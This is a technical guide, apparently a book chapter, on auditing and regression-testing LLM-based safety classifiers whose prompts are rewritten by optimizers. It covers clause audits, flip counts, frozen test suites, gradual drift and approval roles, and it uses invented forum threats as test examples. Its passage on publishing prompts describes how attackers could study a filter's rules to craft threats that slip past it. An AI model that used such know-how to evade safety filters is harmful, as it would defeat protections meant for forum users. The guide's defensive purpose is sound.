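The annotators also rated 30% of the deliberately altered rewrites as preserving all six dimensions. This could mean either that the rewriting model often failed to change the meaning or that the annotators missed the change. If the annotators missed it, some rewrites certified as equivalent probably weren't, which would make the excess flip rates too high.

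Such disputes can show an operator where the policy is unclear. Chakrabarti and colleagues treated differences between two wordings mainly as a sign of this, and rewrote the policy. If the forum's specialists can't agree whether "wishes for something bad" is a kind of threat, its moderators are unlikely to agree either, and the operator needs to settle the question in the written policy before an optimizer's rewrite does.

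## Reading and tracing an optimized prompt

Policy specialists can compare an optimized prompt with the written policy only if they can identify the prompt's rules. This takes a minute for the forum's original four-sentence prompt, but a prompt from a long optimizer run can fill pages with headings, examples and repeated warnings.

### What GEPA's prompts look like

Agrawal and colleagues published GEPA's best prompts in full. None belongs to a safety classifier, but one does a related job. It rewrites users' requests so that an outside model can help without seeing private information. GEPA started from a two-sentence prompt that scored 82.3 on the validation set. An early rewrite scored 91.0, and two later ones scored 94.4 and 94.7. The final prompt is about two pages long, with four numbered sections of guidance, a list of pitfalls and a summary. The instruction to remove a name completely,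 not just obscure it, appears twice. The prompt also includes a person's full name, presumably from a training request, as an example of what to remove.

Other prompts include complete examples. A prompt for answering trivia questions contains three sample questions with answers, including one about a racing driver's nickname. A prompt for summarizing evidence gives two examples of a clear statement: that Stan Kroenke owns Sports Direct and the football club Arsenal, and that Mike Ashley founded Sports Direct and owns Newcastle United. The first is wrong because Kroenke owns Arsenal but not Sports Direct.

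Some rules seem to come from the optimizer's own instructions. GEPA prompts the rewriting model to collect "niche and domain specific factual information" about the task, along with any generalizable strategy. In a prompt for a test of exact instruction-following, these instructions became rules that answers must include niche facts and use a generalizable strategy. The prompt for the system's next step has a rule to avoid generalizable strategies unless instructed otherwise. An auditor who finds a rule that fits neither the policy nor the labels should therefore read the optimizer's instructions too.

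GEPA's prompts are up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which consist mostly of worked examples. Examples are harder to audit because the reader has to guess what rule the classifier will draw from each one.

### Readable rules may not explain the verdicts

Reading a prompt shows what its rules require, but not whether those rules produce the verdicts. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) had eight language models decide loan applications, hospital triage and academic appeals under written rules. One clause in each set of rules made personal stories inadmissible. Replacing a neutral passage with an emotional one changed the approval rate by only 0.1 points. When Chun and Elkins deleted the clause, the stories shifted approvals by 0.9 points, which they considered negligible. Something other than the clause, perhaps their training, apparently led the models to ignore the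 stories, although a reader of the prompt would naturally credit the clause.

Text that looks irrelevant can also change the results, as the trivia about honey and dolphins did. Agrawal and colleagues found the immediate cause by reading the outputs. GPT-5 Mini had ended most of its responses by copying the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in.

A prompt can work without being readable. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) point out in *BayesPrompt* that software searching only for the prompt most likely to elicit a given answer consistently produces unintelligible strings. Their method adds a preference for natural language to the search.

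Some evidence suggests that the content of optimized prompts matters. Prompts that GEPA optimized for Qwen3 8B also raised the average score of GPT-4.1 mini, a different company's model, by 9 points. If the gains had depended only on Qwen3 8B's quirks, they probably wouldn't have carried over so well. But this evidence is about whole prompts, and an auditor has to judge individual sentences.

Asking the classifier which rule it used is an unreliable shortcut. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a sentiment classification study in which DeepSeek-V3.2 was asked to explain why each step of its reasoning was necessary. The model wrote more steps, but the measured necessity of those steps rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. A classifier might similarly cite a rule that had no effect on its verdict.

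### A clause audit

An auditor can trace an optimized prompt in five steps:

1. Split the prompt into rules that each settle one thing, counting examples and default verdicts as rules.
2. Link each rule to the clause of the written policy that supports it, or mark it as unsupported.
3. Delete each rule in turn, run the same messages again, and count the verdicts that change.
4. Delete all the rules linked to the same clause at once, and count again.
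5. Look for clauses of the written policy that have no rule.

Each version of the prompt needs several runs because the model's answers can vary from run to run. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, which removes each of three parts of a prompt in turn and samples five answers each time. In one arithmetic puzzle, the model answered "1", meaning one hour, in all five runs of the full prompt. When the request to convert minutes into hours was removed, it usually answered "60".

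Deleting a rule also shortens the prompt and changes the position of everything after it. An auditor can separate this effect from that of the rule's content by replacing the rule instead of deleting it. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) tests whether an instruction inside a document is necessary by removing it in one version and, in three others, replacing it with a background sentence, an optional suggestion or a related note with no binding force. If deleting a rule changes many verdicts but replacing it with a neutral sentence doesn't, the classifier is probably reacting to the prompt's layout.

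The test also needs a change that should alter the answer, because a classifier that always gives the same answer would make every rule look useless. In one loan case, Chun and Elkins raised the applicant's credit score from 672 to 700, above the required 680, which should have turned a refusal into an approval. Across all the cases, the models responded correctly to changes like this 82.2% of the time.

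### Five rules on the forum

Suppose the optimizer has produced this prompt for the forum:

> 1. Answer VIOLATION if the writer says they will hurt someone or damage their property.
> 2. Answer VIOLATION if the message hints that harm may come to a named person.
> 3. Answer VIOLATION if the message expresses mock concern for a named person.
> 4. Answer VIOLATION if the message says where a private person works.
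> 5. Otherwise answer SAFE, including for harsh criticism of what someone said or did in public.

The team runs each version of the prompt five times on its 1,000 labelled messages and takes the majority verdict for each message. When the team repeats this with an unchanged prompt, two verdicts change, so a difference that small between versions is not evidence that they behave differently.

| Deleted | Supporting clause | Verdicts changed | What changes |
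|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | Remove threats | 6 | Direct threats get through |
| Rule 2 | Remove threats | 2 | No more than chance |
| Rule 3 | Remove threats | 1 | No more than chance |
| Rule 4 | None | 11 | Permitted messages are no longer blocked |
| Rule 5 | Allow harsh criticism | 12 | Criticism is blocked |
| Rules 2 and 3 together | Remove threats | 31 | Veiled threats get through |

Deleting either rule 2 or rule 3 alone changes almost nothing because the other still applies. For example, "Shame if your brakes failed tomorrow, Sam" both hints at harm and expresses mock concern, so either rule catches it. An engineer who looked only at single deletions might remove both rules as unnecessary, and 31 veiled threats would then get through.

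Testing every pair of rules would reveal this overlap, but a prompt with 40 rules has 780 pairs, which would take 3.9 million model calls at 5,000 calls per version. The test would still miss cases where three rules all cover the same messages. Deleting a whole group of rules linked to one clause takes far fewer calls and catches overlaps of any size within the group. It can miss overlaps between groups, so the auditor should also test pairs with similar wording.

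Rule 1 has little effect because the model flags most direct threats anyway. The team should still keep it, since it states the policy and a different model might need it. Rule 4 clearly works, but nothing in the written policy supports it, so the policy team has to add it to the policy or remove it from the prompt.

Step 5 reveals a gap that no deletion could. The written policy forbids degrading another person, but the prompt has no rule about that. The classifier may still flag most insults by default, in which case the team's scores would look fine. But a model update could weaken that behavior, as Yang and colleagues found with other unstated requirements.

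A rule may have a count of zero because the test messages include nothing it covers. For example, a rule about threats against poll workers will change no verdicts if none of the 1,000 messages contains such a threat. Before calling a rule idle, the auditor should write some messages that the rule ought to catch and test it on them.

### Limits on editing

A clause audit is easier if the optimizer can't change much between versions. The simplest control is a cap on length. Long prompts can also hurt results. The software developer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic recently cut the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, by 80%, and that long lists of prohibitions can lower the quality of the latest models' work. But a cap may lead the optimizer to drop exceptions, so the team should lock those and apply the cap only to the other rules.

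Another control is a limit on how far the wording can move. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *POaaS*, built a system that cleans up users' questions for small models. It does not edit classifier rules, but it uses limits that could apply to them. For an original text x and a rewrite x′, it computes

drift = 1 − similarity(x, x′)

and rejects the rewrite if the drift is above a set limit. It also caps the ratio of new length to old, checks that names, numbers and quotations survive, and leaves a question alone if it already looks clear.

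With a 3-billion-parameter model, POaaS raised average accuracy on three reasoning tests from 63.7% to 66.0%, while three optimizers without a length cap lowered it to between 48.8% and 59.8%. This is only weak evidence that limits such as the length cap caused the difference, because the other optimizers had to write their prompts with the same small model, while POaaS used specially trained helpers and could add facts to a question.

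The similarity measure also compares only words, not meanings. Changing the last word of the forum's original prompt from VIOLATION to SAFE reverses its default but leaves 32 of its 33 words the same. A harmless paraphrase of the whole prompt, however, would exceed any strict limit. The software should also compare each version with the last one that people approved, because if it compares only with the previous version, a series of small edits can replace the entire prompt.

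An operator can instead allow only a few edits per release, as SkillOpt does within each round. This makes it easier to find which edit changed a verdict, but a small edit can still do damage. In April 2026, Anthropic added two length limits to Claude Code's system prompt: 25 words for text between tool calls and 100 words for final responses. According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal testing had found no problem. Broader ablations, which are tests that remove parts of a system to measure their effect, later showed a 3% drop in quality on two models, and Anthropic withdrew the limits after four days. Both limits were easy to read, but Anthropic needed ablations on a wider range of tasks to discover their effect.

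Reviewers should work from the output of ordinary comparison software, which lists every changed word without interpreting the changes. Those with little time may prefer a summary written by a language model, and TextReg already uses a model to compare old and new prompts. But reviewers should treat such a summary only as a guide to the list, because it might describe the switch from VIOLATION to SAFE as "clarified how to handle criticism". Ding and colleagues' model judge also often preferred drifted rubrics to the originals.

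### Precedents in place of a prompt

A design from November 2026 avoids the problem of rewritten rules by having no rules in the prompt at all. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, classify a post by comparing it with posts that moderators have already labelled:

1. A trained model extracts the post's topic, main claim, style and most suspicious phrases.
2. A second model turns this extract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
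3. Software finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000.
4. Each of these cases votes for its own label, but only if its similarity to the post reaches a threshold set for that case.
5. The label with the most votes wins. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a person.

To change the policy, moderators relabel the affected cases. Nobody edits a prompt or retrains a model.

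Lu and colleagues tested the system on the dataset from *Case as Judge*, in which a policy change alters a fifth of the labels. It consists of posts about conflict between men and women from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, which moderators sorted into four risk levels. These are averages over the four levels, in percent:

| Method | Precision, old policy | Precision, new policy | Recall, old policy | Recall, new policy |
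|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6 | 82.9 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Class-RAG, a trained classifier that also looks up examples | 79.5 | 66.0 | 78.6 | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 77.2 | 65.1 | 76.6 | 65.6 |
| Policy in a prompt, no examples | 49.8 | 45.9 | 49.8 | 46.1 |

CaseLaw adapted to the new policy far better than the trained classifiers. But relabelling a fifth of a 40,000-case library means about 8,000 labels, which is a lot for one policy change. The prompt in the last row is also a weak baseline, because nobody had optimized it. Under the new policy, about 12% of safe posts still received a risk label or went to a human reviewer, which would be a heavy burden on a large platform.

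Each verdict is easy to trace because an auditor can look up the cases used in the vote. When Lu and colleagues ran the system five times on 5,000 posts, the five most similar cases for each post were the same every time. When GPT-6.1-sol extracted the features instead, those cases changed for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of unsafe ones.

The policy as a whole is much harder to read. Nobody can read 40,000 cases, each with its own threshold, and say what the platform forbids. Each case comes with a written rationale, but the rationale isn't counted in the vote. If a moderator corrects a rationale and forgets the label, the case will look right to a reader, but its vote will still reflect the old policy. After a policy change, moderators use similarity and keyword searches to find the affected cases, so any affected case they miss also keeps its old vote.

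The mix of cases affects verdicts even if every label is correct. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the lowest recall for any label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. When near-duplicates made up three-quarters of the library, average F1 fell from 83.8 to 69.5. If the forum used this design and added 300 almost identical threats about cars, those cases could outweigh the few harmless precedents when a neighbour mentions Sam's broken tail light. The case library needs an equivalent of the clause audit, such as removing a batch of similar cases and counting the verdicts that change.

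### Publishing the prompt

Forum members have a strong interest in knowing the rules that decide whether their posts appear. If they could read the classifier prompt, someone would soon ask why recommending Sam's garage counts as a violation. Publishing the prompt would also let outside researchers rerun the clause audit, and it would make unannounced changes harder to hide.

The Claude Code episode shows how secrecy can damage an operator's relationship with its customers, although it concerned a coding tool and not a safety filter. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problems to three changes and denied that the company ever degrades its models on purpose. Publishing the system prompt would have revealed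 only one of the three changes, because the other two, as LeadDev describes them, were a lower default for how much the model reasons and a bug that discarded its earlier reasoning.

The argument for secrecy, and Oracle's reason for keeping MAS-Guard's prompts private, is that a published prompt helps people evade the filter. This is a serious concern for a classifier built on a downloadable model, because anyone with the prompt could run an exact copy and try thousands of wordings without the operator noticing. Secrecy only slows attackers, since they can still learn from which of their messages disappear, but the operator can see and limit those attempts.

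Publishing a prompt helps attackers more when its rules are narrow. A rule against hinting at harm to a named person reveals little beyond the written policy, but an attacker who reads a rule about faults in people's cars could make threats about garden sheds instead. Optimized prompts tend to contain more of these narrow details. They may also quote real messages, and GEPA's privacy prompt included a real-looking name. An operator would have to remove private material before publishing anything, and a library like CaseLaw's could hardly be published because it consists of people's posts.

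For most filters, the best compromise is probably to publish the written policy in full and show the exact prompt to auditors in confidence. Members lose little if every rule in the prompt traces back to a published clause. If a rule doesn't, as with the forum's rule about workplaces, members are subject to a rule they can't know about, and the operator should either add it to the published policy or delete it from the prompt.

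## Regression tests between versions

A new prompt can get messages wrong that the old one got right, even if every rule in it traces back to the written policy. Software engineers call such a loss a regression, and they look for it by running the same tests on both versions. For a classifier, a regression test should count negative flips, which are items that the old version classified correctly and the new version gets wrong.

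### Repairs and breaks

Suppose the forum runs its old and new prompts on 10,000 labelled messages:

| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old prompt wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The new prompt raises accuracy from 95% to 96%. It corrects 300 of the forum's verdicts but breaks 200 (2.1%) of the 9,500 that were previously correct.

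This 2.1% is the negative flip rate as defined in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026). *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which introduced the measure for image classifiers, divides by all items instead, which gives 2.0%. The two figures differ much more when the old version was often wrong, so an auditor should ask which one a vendor used. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds the share of the new version's errors that are negative flips. Here that share is 200 of 400, so the old prompt had classified half of the new prompt's errors correctly.

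Prompt optimizers often produce many flips for a small net gain. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, counted them on held-out items for nine combinations of task and model. In five of the nine, the number of items that changed was at least five times the net change. These are some of the results:

| Task | Model | Test items | Repaired | Broken | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
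| Is this statement hearsay? | GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Is this statement hearsay? | GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 |
| Following exact instructions | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 |
| Removing private data | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 |

Of the tasks tested, hearsay is the most similar to safety classification, since the model applies a written legal rule and answers yes or no. About a third of the verdicts on it changed, while accuracy hardly changed. However, the test sets are small, and Mitra and Mahmud did not measure jitter, which probably accounts for some of the flips.

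They also tried giving the optimizer feedback on which items its last edit had repaired and which it had broken. On the hearsay task, this cut the number of changed items in the optimizer's own data by about 40%, but accuracy on the test set did not improve. *HERO* (2026), a study of program generation, measured the ratio of repairs to breaks over several rounds. The ratio averaged 2.23 when the optimizer was given both successes and failures and 1.91 when it was given only failures, compared with 1.5 for the forum.

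### A test that uses only the changed messages

The old and new prompts are both right on 9,300 messages and both wrong on 200. Those 9,500 messages can't show which prompt is better, so McNemar's test, the standard paired test, uses only the other 500, on which one prompt is right and the other wrong.

If the prompts were equally good, each of the 500 would be as likely to be a repair as a break. The team would expect 250 repairs, with a standard deviation of about 11. It got 300, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about once in 100,000 times. The test also works on small samples. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), one method fixes eight of 20 problems and breaks one. With nine changed items, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

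The forum's team can run both prompts on 10,000 unlabelled messages and have people label only the 500 on which the prompts disagree. The rest don't need labels because there are only two possible verdicts, so prompts that agree on a message are both right or both wrong. The labellers should not know which prompt gave which verdict.

A test on 1,000 messages would be much less conclusive. At the same rates, it would find 30 repairs and 20 breaks, and chance would produce a gap that large about 20% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this one-point improvement, the team would need about 3,900 messages. Some differences are too small for any realistic test to detect. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) includes two models that differed on 241 questions, with one ahead by a single question. Telling them apart would take roughly 2.4 million questions.

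An auditor may care only whether the new version is worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a one-sided form of the test for this purpose and uses it to detect a small loss of accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B. But a test may find no significant loss because it had too few items, especially for a policy clause with only about 20 messages.

The team should also repeat its runs before counting flips. *VERSE* (2026), which optimizes the software around AI agents, reports that about half of the flips seen in a single run did not recur in a second.

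### Reading the 200 breaks

McNemar's test gives every message equal weight, so somebody has to read the 200 breaks. Suppose the forum sorts its changed messages like this:

| Topic | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Violating** | | |
| Veiled threats | 190 | 5 |
| Direct threats | 4 | 12 |
| Degrading insults | 16 | 43 |
| **Permitted** | | |
| Elections and council votes | 10 | 95 |
| Disputes between neighbours | 40 | 15 |
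| Everything else | 40 | 30 |

Nearly half of the breaks are permitted messages about elections, which suggests that one new rule is too broad. The 12 direct threats are fewer but more serious. If one of them gives Sam's address and a time, most operators would hold the release for that message alone, however many veiled threats the new prompt catches.

The policy team can make such decisions more consistent by grading the messages by severity before it sees any results. For example, one confirmed break on a critical message could block the release, while each less serious category has its own limit. A break should count as confirmed if the new prompt gets the message wrong in most of several runs. Some breaks will turn out to be labelling errors, which is another reason to read them. Reading 200 messages at a minute each takes a little over three hours.

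### Building the frozen suite

A large random sample shows how often a prompt misclassifies messages, but it may contain no example of last year's worst incident. To test such cases, a team also needs a frozen regression suite, which is a smaller set of chosen messages with settled labels that stays the same for every version.

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes a regression suite for software used in clinical research. The suite combines core tasks with failures the team has already seen, and the team reruns it whenever the model, the prompt or the system's document collection changes. Attacks found in red-teaming become permanent tests. Nobody has yet evaluated the framework across organizations, and it doesn't set pass marks.

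A forum's suite could draw on five sources:

| Source | Example | What a break would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses of the written policy | "Councillor Reyes's budget is a disgrace." | The prompt no longer applies a stated rule or exception |
| Past incidents | "Shame if your brakes failed tomorrow, Sam." | An old gap has reopened |
| Permitted look-alikes | "Shame if you missed the bakery, Sam." | The prompt is reacting to the form of a threat |
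| Decided appeals | A recommendation of the garage where Sam works, restored after review | The forum would repeat a mistake it has admitted |
| Messages kept secret from the optimizer | Threats about garden sheds | The rewrite may have fitted only the tests it could see |

Appeals are useful because a second person has already considered the case. The team should include rejected appeals as well, since these are violations that somebody argued were harmless. But appeals cover only removed messages, and mostly those of members who are willing to complain. The team has to find threats the filter missed through members' reports or by having people search for them.

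The secret part matters because an optimizer can learn the tests. In a diagnostic run, Mitra and Mahmud let their optimizer see the test examples as feedback, and accuracy on those examples reached 95.3%, compared with 73.4% without that feedback. As with a held-out test set, someone outside the optimization team should hold the secret messages. Once an engineer has seen one, it should move to the open part of the suite and a new one should replace it.

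The suite must also contain messages that the current prompt gets right, since only those can show whether a new prompt breaks something that worked. In VERSE, one of the optimizer's proposals was tested only on tasks it was meant to fix. It repaired three tasks but broke two that had worked. As a result, the optimizer's instructions now require each round of testing to include a "regression canary", a task that already passes.

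Zhou suggests running the full suite for major changes, such as a new model provider, and only part of it for small edits to a prompt. Running only part is risky for a filter, because adding or deleting one exception can change hundreds of verdicts. Running the filter on a few thousand messages takes little effort compared with labelling them, so the forum might as well run the whole suite every time.

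### Losses that add up

A release rule that allows small losses can permit a large one over time. Suppose the forum accepts any new prompt whose TPR on insults is no more than 5 points below that of the last release. If the TPR starts at 97%, six releases could each lower it by 5 points, to 67%, and every one would pass. Sangfor's release rule has the same weakness.

Small losses can add up over successive versions, a problem drug regulators call biocreep. A new drug has to be almost as good as an existing one, the next drug almost as good as that, and after several approvals the latest may be much worse than the first. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the problem for medical software that learns from new data. In its scheme, an update is acceptable if no measure falls by more than a set margin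 and at least one improves. For a filter, the measures could be the TPR and the share of permitted messages that pass. With a 2-point margin, an update could lower the TPR by 2 points in exchange for a tiny reduction in false flags, and six such updates would lower it by 12 points.

Measurement errors add to the problem, because the more versions a developer submits, the more likely an unacceptable one is to pass by chance. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, performance regularly deteriorated under simple approval policies. Policies that limited the number of bad approvals over the whole series reduced the deterioration and still approved most good updates. According to a follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), such guarantees hold only if the data keep coming from the same distribution. The operators of a forum cannot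 assume this if users change their wording to get past the filter.

The simplest protection is a fixed reference version. The forum chooses a release that its policy team has examined closely, and requires every later prompt to fall no more than 5 points below it in each category. In the insults example, the first release would pass at 92% and the second would fail. The forum still needs to compare each prompt with the last release, because the reference alone doesn't protect later gains. If a prompt raised the TPR on veiled threats from 68% to 98%, the next one could drop to 63% and still pass the reference check.

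The team can run a reference version on new test messages only if it has kept both the prompt and the model. This is easy with a downloaded model. If a provider withdraws a hosted model, the team is left with its saved verdicts, which cover only the old messages. The team should replace the reference only by deliberate decision, because a reference that changes with every release offers no protection against gradual drift.

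### Patches that help alone and harm together

Testing each edit separately can miss a problem that appears only when two are combined. Suppose an optimizer proposes two rules for a forum's classifier. The first allows messages that merely quote someone else's threat, so that members can report threats they have received. The second treats anything in quotation marks as someone else's words. Each rule might pass on its own, but together they would let anyone post a threat by putting it in quotation marks.

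Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Local Edits, Global Ripples*, built a release test for such conflicts. Their system, RIPPLE, edits the prompt of an AI agent that writes and repairs workflow files, so it is not a safety classifier. The prompt has seven sections, and each edit, or patch, adds a prewritten instruction to one of them. RIPPLE works like this:

1. Run the agent three times on each training task and use fixed rules to diagnose the failures.
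2. Look up a patch for each kind of failure.
3. Test each patch alone on the starting prompt, and drop those that don't raise the average reward, a combined score for success, correctness, restraint in editing and cost.
4. Starting with the patch that helped most, add each one to the prompt with all the patches accepted so far, and rerun a set of replay tasks.
5. Keep the patch if the replay reward falls by no more than 0.05 and correctness by no more than 0.10.

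One patch, F2a, told the agent to look up identifiers only for newly added resources and to keep existing ones that appeared valid. Alone, it raised the training reward by 0.0465. When RIPPLE added it to four accepted patches, the replay reward fell by 0.2257, the share of workflows that passed validation dropped from 35.4% to zero, and RIPPLE rejected the patch. Mao and colleagues blame a conflict with an earlier patch that required the agent to look up every identifier. F2a let the agent keep existing identifiers, some of which were out of date.

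The conflict may depend on the order of the patches. A different run accepted F2a first and the lookup patch later, and its finished prompt raised success on 39 held-out tasks from 54.7% to 76.1%. A run without the replay test accepted all five patches plus one more and reached 71.8%, slightly above the 69.2% for the run that rejected F2a. The replay set was small, with at most 16 tasks. RIPPLE shows why a team should test the combined prompt, but it gives little evidence that this particular test improves the final result.

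Losses also added up in the same run. The first accepted patch raised the replay reward from 0.431 to 0.503, and the next three lowered it to 0.496, 0.456 and 0.443. Each drop was within the tolerance of 0.05, but together they came to 0.06. Mao and colleagues suggest limiting the total loss where this matters. Success on the replay tasks also fell, from 52.1% after the first patch to 35.4% after the fourth, which was lower than before any patch. RIPPLE had no separate limit on success, and gains elsewhere kept the reward above its starting level. A filter's release test should therefore have a separate limit for every measure the operator cares about.

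### When the model changes

A classifier's verdicts can also change when the operator moves to a newer model, even if the prompt stays the same. Mitra and Mahmud cite a 2024 study by Ma and colleagues on toxicity detection, a task close to the forum's, in which 10.9% of individual predictions regressed across updates to hosted models.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied models that grade, from 0 to 3, how well a passage answers a search query. They kept the prompts fixed and compared successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. With a prompt that asks directly for a grade, the regression rate was 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, but 28.0% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini. Even when Gemini Flash Lite became more accurate overall, 5.7% of judgements regressed.

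These rates must be shares of all judgements, although the paper describes them as shares of the judgements that the older model got right. Losing 28% of the correct judgements would have lowered GPT Mini's accuracy by at most 17 points, but it fell by 20 to 22. The newer model therefore got nearly half of the judgements wrong that the older one had got right.

More detailed instructions did not reliably help. When the models graded each passage against a list of questions, the regression rate for the GPT Mini update fell from 28.0% to 11.5%, but the rate for the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash rose from 4.8% to 11.5%. In about 18% of the Gemini regressions on this task, the newer model reasoned soundly and then gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. Yu and colleagues used a language model to sort the regressions by cause and checked 50 by hand. They also repeated the Gemini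 runs and found that overall accuracy was stable, but they don't report how many individual grades changed, so some of the smaller rates may mostly reflect random variation between runs.

An operator should run the full suite for every new model, even if the prompt stays the same. If the prompt is changing too, the operator should also test the old prompt on the new model and the new prompt on the old model. Otherwise, it can't tell which change caused a failure and may waste time rewriting a rule that wasn't at fault.

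### No reliable warning sign

Testing would take less work if a team could predict which items will flip and check only those. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that predict flips in six updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They tried the models' confidence and several measures of how much the new model's internal state or output probabilities differed from the old one's. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while changes in output probabilities helped more often on harder mathematics and programming. No signal was best for every task and update, and combining them rarely helped.

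Even the good results depended on knowing which questions the old model had answered correctly. Among those questions on one multiple-choice test, ranking by the new model's confidence put a random flipped question (one the new model got wrong) above a random unflipped one 82% to 85% of the time. Across all the questions, where the team would not know which old answers were right, this fell to between 59% and 63%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

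Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In the best of three cases, this recovered 29.4% of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. The other two cases showed no clear net gain, because the old model also missed questions that the new one would have answered correctly.

Before a release, the forum can run both versions and list every message on which they disagree, so it doesn't need to predict flips. People still have to decide which version is right.

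### A suite that grows with the prompt

Teams often don't test this carefully. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026), five practitioners described how they develop applications built on language models. One team had three developers try about 100 queries in an hour or two, and settled on the prompt if the answers looked good. Another could arrange a proper human review only about once a month.

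Lee and Kahng built a tool that turns each failure into a lasting test. It generates difficult messages, and the user marks any wrong verdict and explains why it is wrong. The tool then writes three similar messages to check whether the explanation applies more widely, and proposes an edit to the prompt. It adds all of these messages to the test set and runs the revised prompt on the whole set, showing old and new answers side by side. A language model first judges each new answer, and the user can overrule its judgement.

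In the study, 16 people wrote moderation prompts for a student forum and for restaurant reviews, using the tool for one and a plain editor for the other. They had ten minutes for each. These are the averages:

| | Plain editor | Co-evolution tool |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in the test set | 7.94 | 14.19 |
| Words in the prompt | 81.2 | 111.1 |
| F1 against the person's own labels on 20 unused messages | 0.56 | 0.69 |

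With the tool, 51.9% of the test messages had exposed a failure at some point, compared with 26.7% in the plain editor. The improvement in F1 is encouraging, but the tool also suggested edits and generated examples, so it's unclear from the study how much of the improvement came from the growing test set. Ten minutes is too short to see what happens after a hundred revisions.

One participant expected the test set to grow without end and wanted to hide tests whose results had not changed. Hiding them is sensible, but the team should not delete them, because a test that has passed 50 times may still catch the next regression. The exception is near-duplicates. These can dominate the suite's overall score, so the team should keep only a few varied examples and report results by category.

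Participants also struggled to label borderline messages as right or wrong. A release test needs settled answers, so the forum should keep disputed messages in a separate list until the policy team decides them. One participant worried that users would stop thinking for themselves and let the model judge for them. In a regression suite, a wrong automatic judgement could hide a regression, so a person should check at least every verdict that changed.

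### Retiring a test

Sometimes a test fails because the policy has changed. Suppose the forum decides to forbid posts that say where a private person works. The recommendation of Sam's garage, which was permitted after an appeal, is now a violation. The team should keep the message and change its label so that it tests the new rule. The team should also search the suite for other messages the change affects.

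The reference version will do badly on the relabelled messages because its prompt follows the old rule. For those messages, the team needs a new reference, such as the first prompt that the policy team approves under the new rule. The old reference remains valid for everything else. If the team replaced it entirely because the rule on workplaces changed, they could no longer detect any gradual decline on threats that had occurred before the change.

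Some tests should be retired, for example because the message depends on a feature the forum has removed, or because reviewers agree that nobody can judge it without the rest of the conversation. But a new prompt's failure on a test is never a reason to retire it. The policy team should therefore decide on retirements and new labels before it sees the new prompt's results. If a failure reveals an outdated label, someone who did not work on the prompt should correct it, and the team should then rerun the old and new versions on the corrected suite.

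## Approval, records and monitoring after release

A new prompt that passes its regression tests still needs someone to approve it, because tests can show that it removes messages about where people work, but not whether the forum should remove them.

### Who approves what

An optimizer may propose any wording. If policy specialists find that the new text means the same as the old, an engineer can approve it on the test results. If the meaning has changed, the decision belongs to the owner of the written policy, who should amend that policy before the prompt goes live. On the forum, this could work as follows:

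| Proposed change | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| "Threatens" becomes "makes a threat against" | The engineer responsible for the filter |
| A rule spells out veiled threats, which the policy already forbids | The engineer, once a specialist confirms that the rule covers nothing else |
| A rule forbids naming a private person's workplace | The policy owner, who first has to amend the written policy |
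| The prompt catches more threats but wrongly flags more messages | The policy owner, even if the rules mean the same |
| The prompt stays the same but the model changes | The engineer, unless block rates change on some topic |

The person who ran the optimizer should not approve the rules it produced. The forum also needs a faster approval process for emergencies, such as a wave of threats on a Saturday night. An engineer on duty could approve a temporary rule that expires after three days unless the policy owner confirms it.

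*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar hierarchy. Policy experts write the rules and are their "ultimate interpreters". Trained specialists apply the rules to a gold set, a collection of carefully labelled items that Pinterest uses to evaluate its other reviewers and its language models. Every label refers to a fixed version of the policy.

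When the policy changes, the specialists relabel the gold set before anyone edits a prompt. Comparing the old and new labels shows how many items the change affects and in which direction. If the forum did this for its workplace rule, the policy owner would see the recommendation of Sam's garage among the new violations and might reconsider.

Tian and colleagues then test each prompt against the new labels only. This can miss regressions, because a large gain on the new rule can hide a loss on an old one. They are therefore too optimistic in arguing that the test is enough because a prompt that has become worse on unchanged rules will have a lower overall score.

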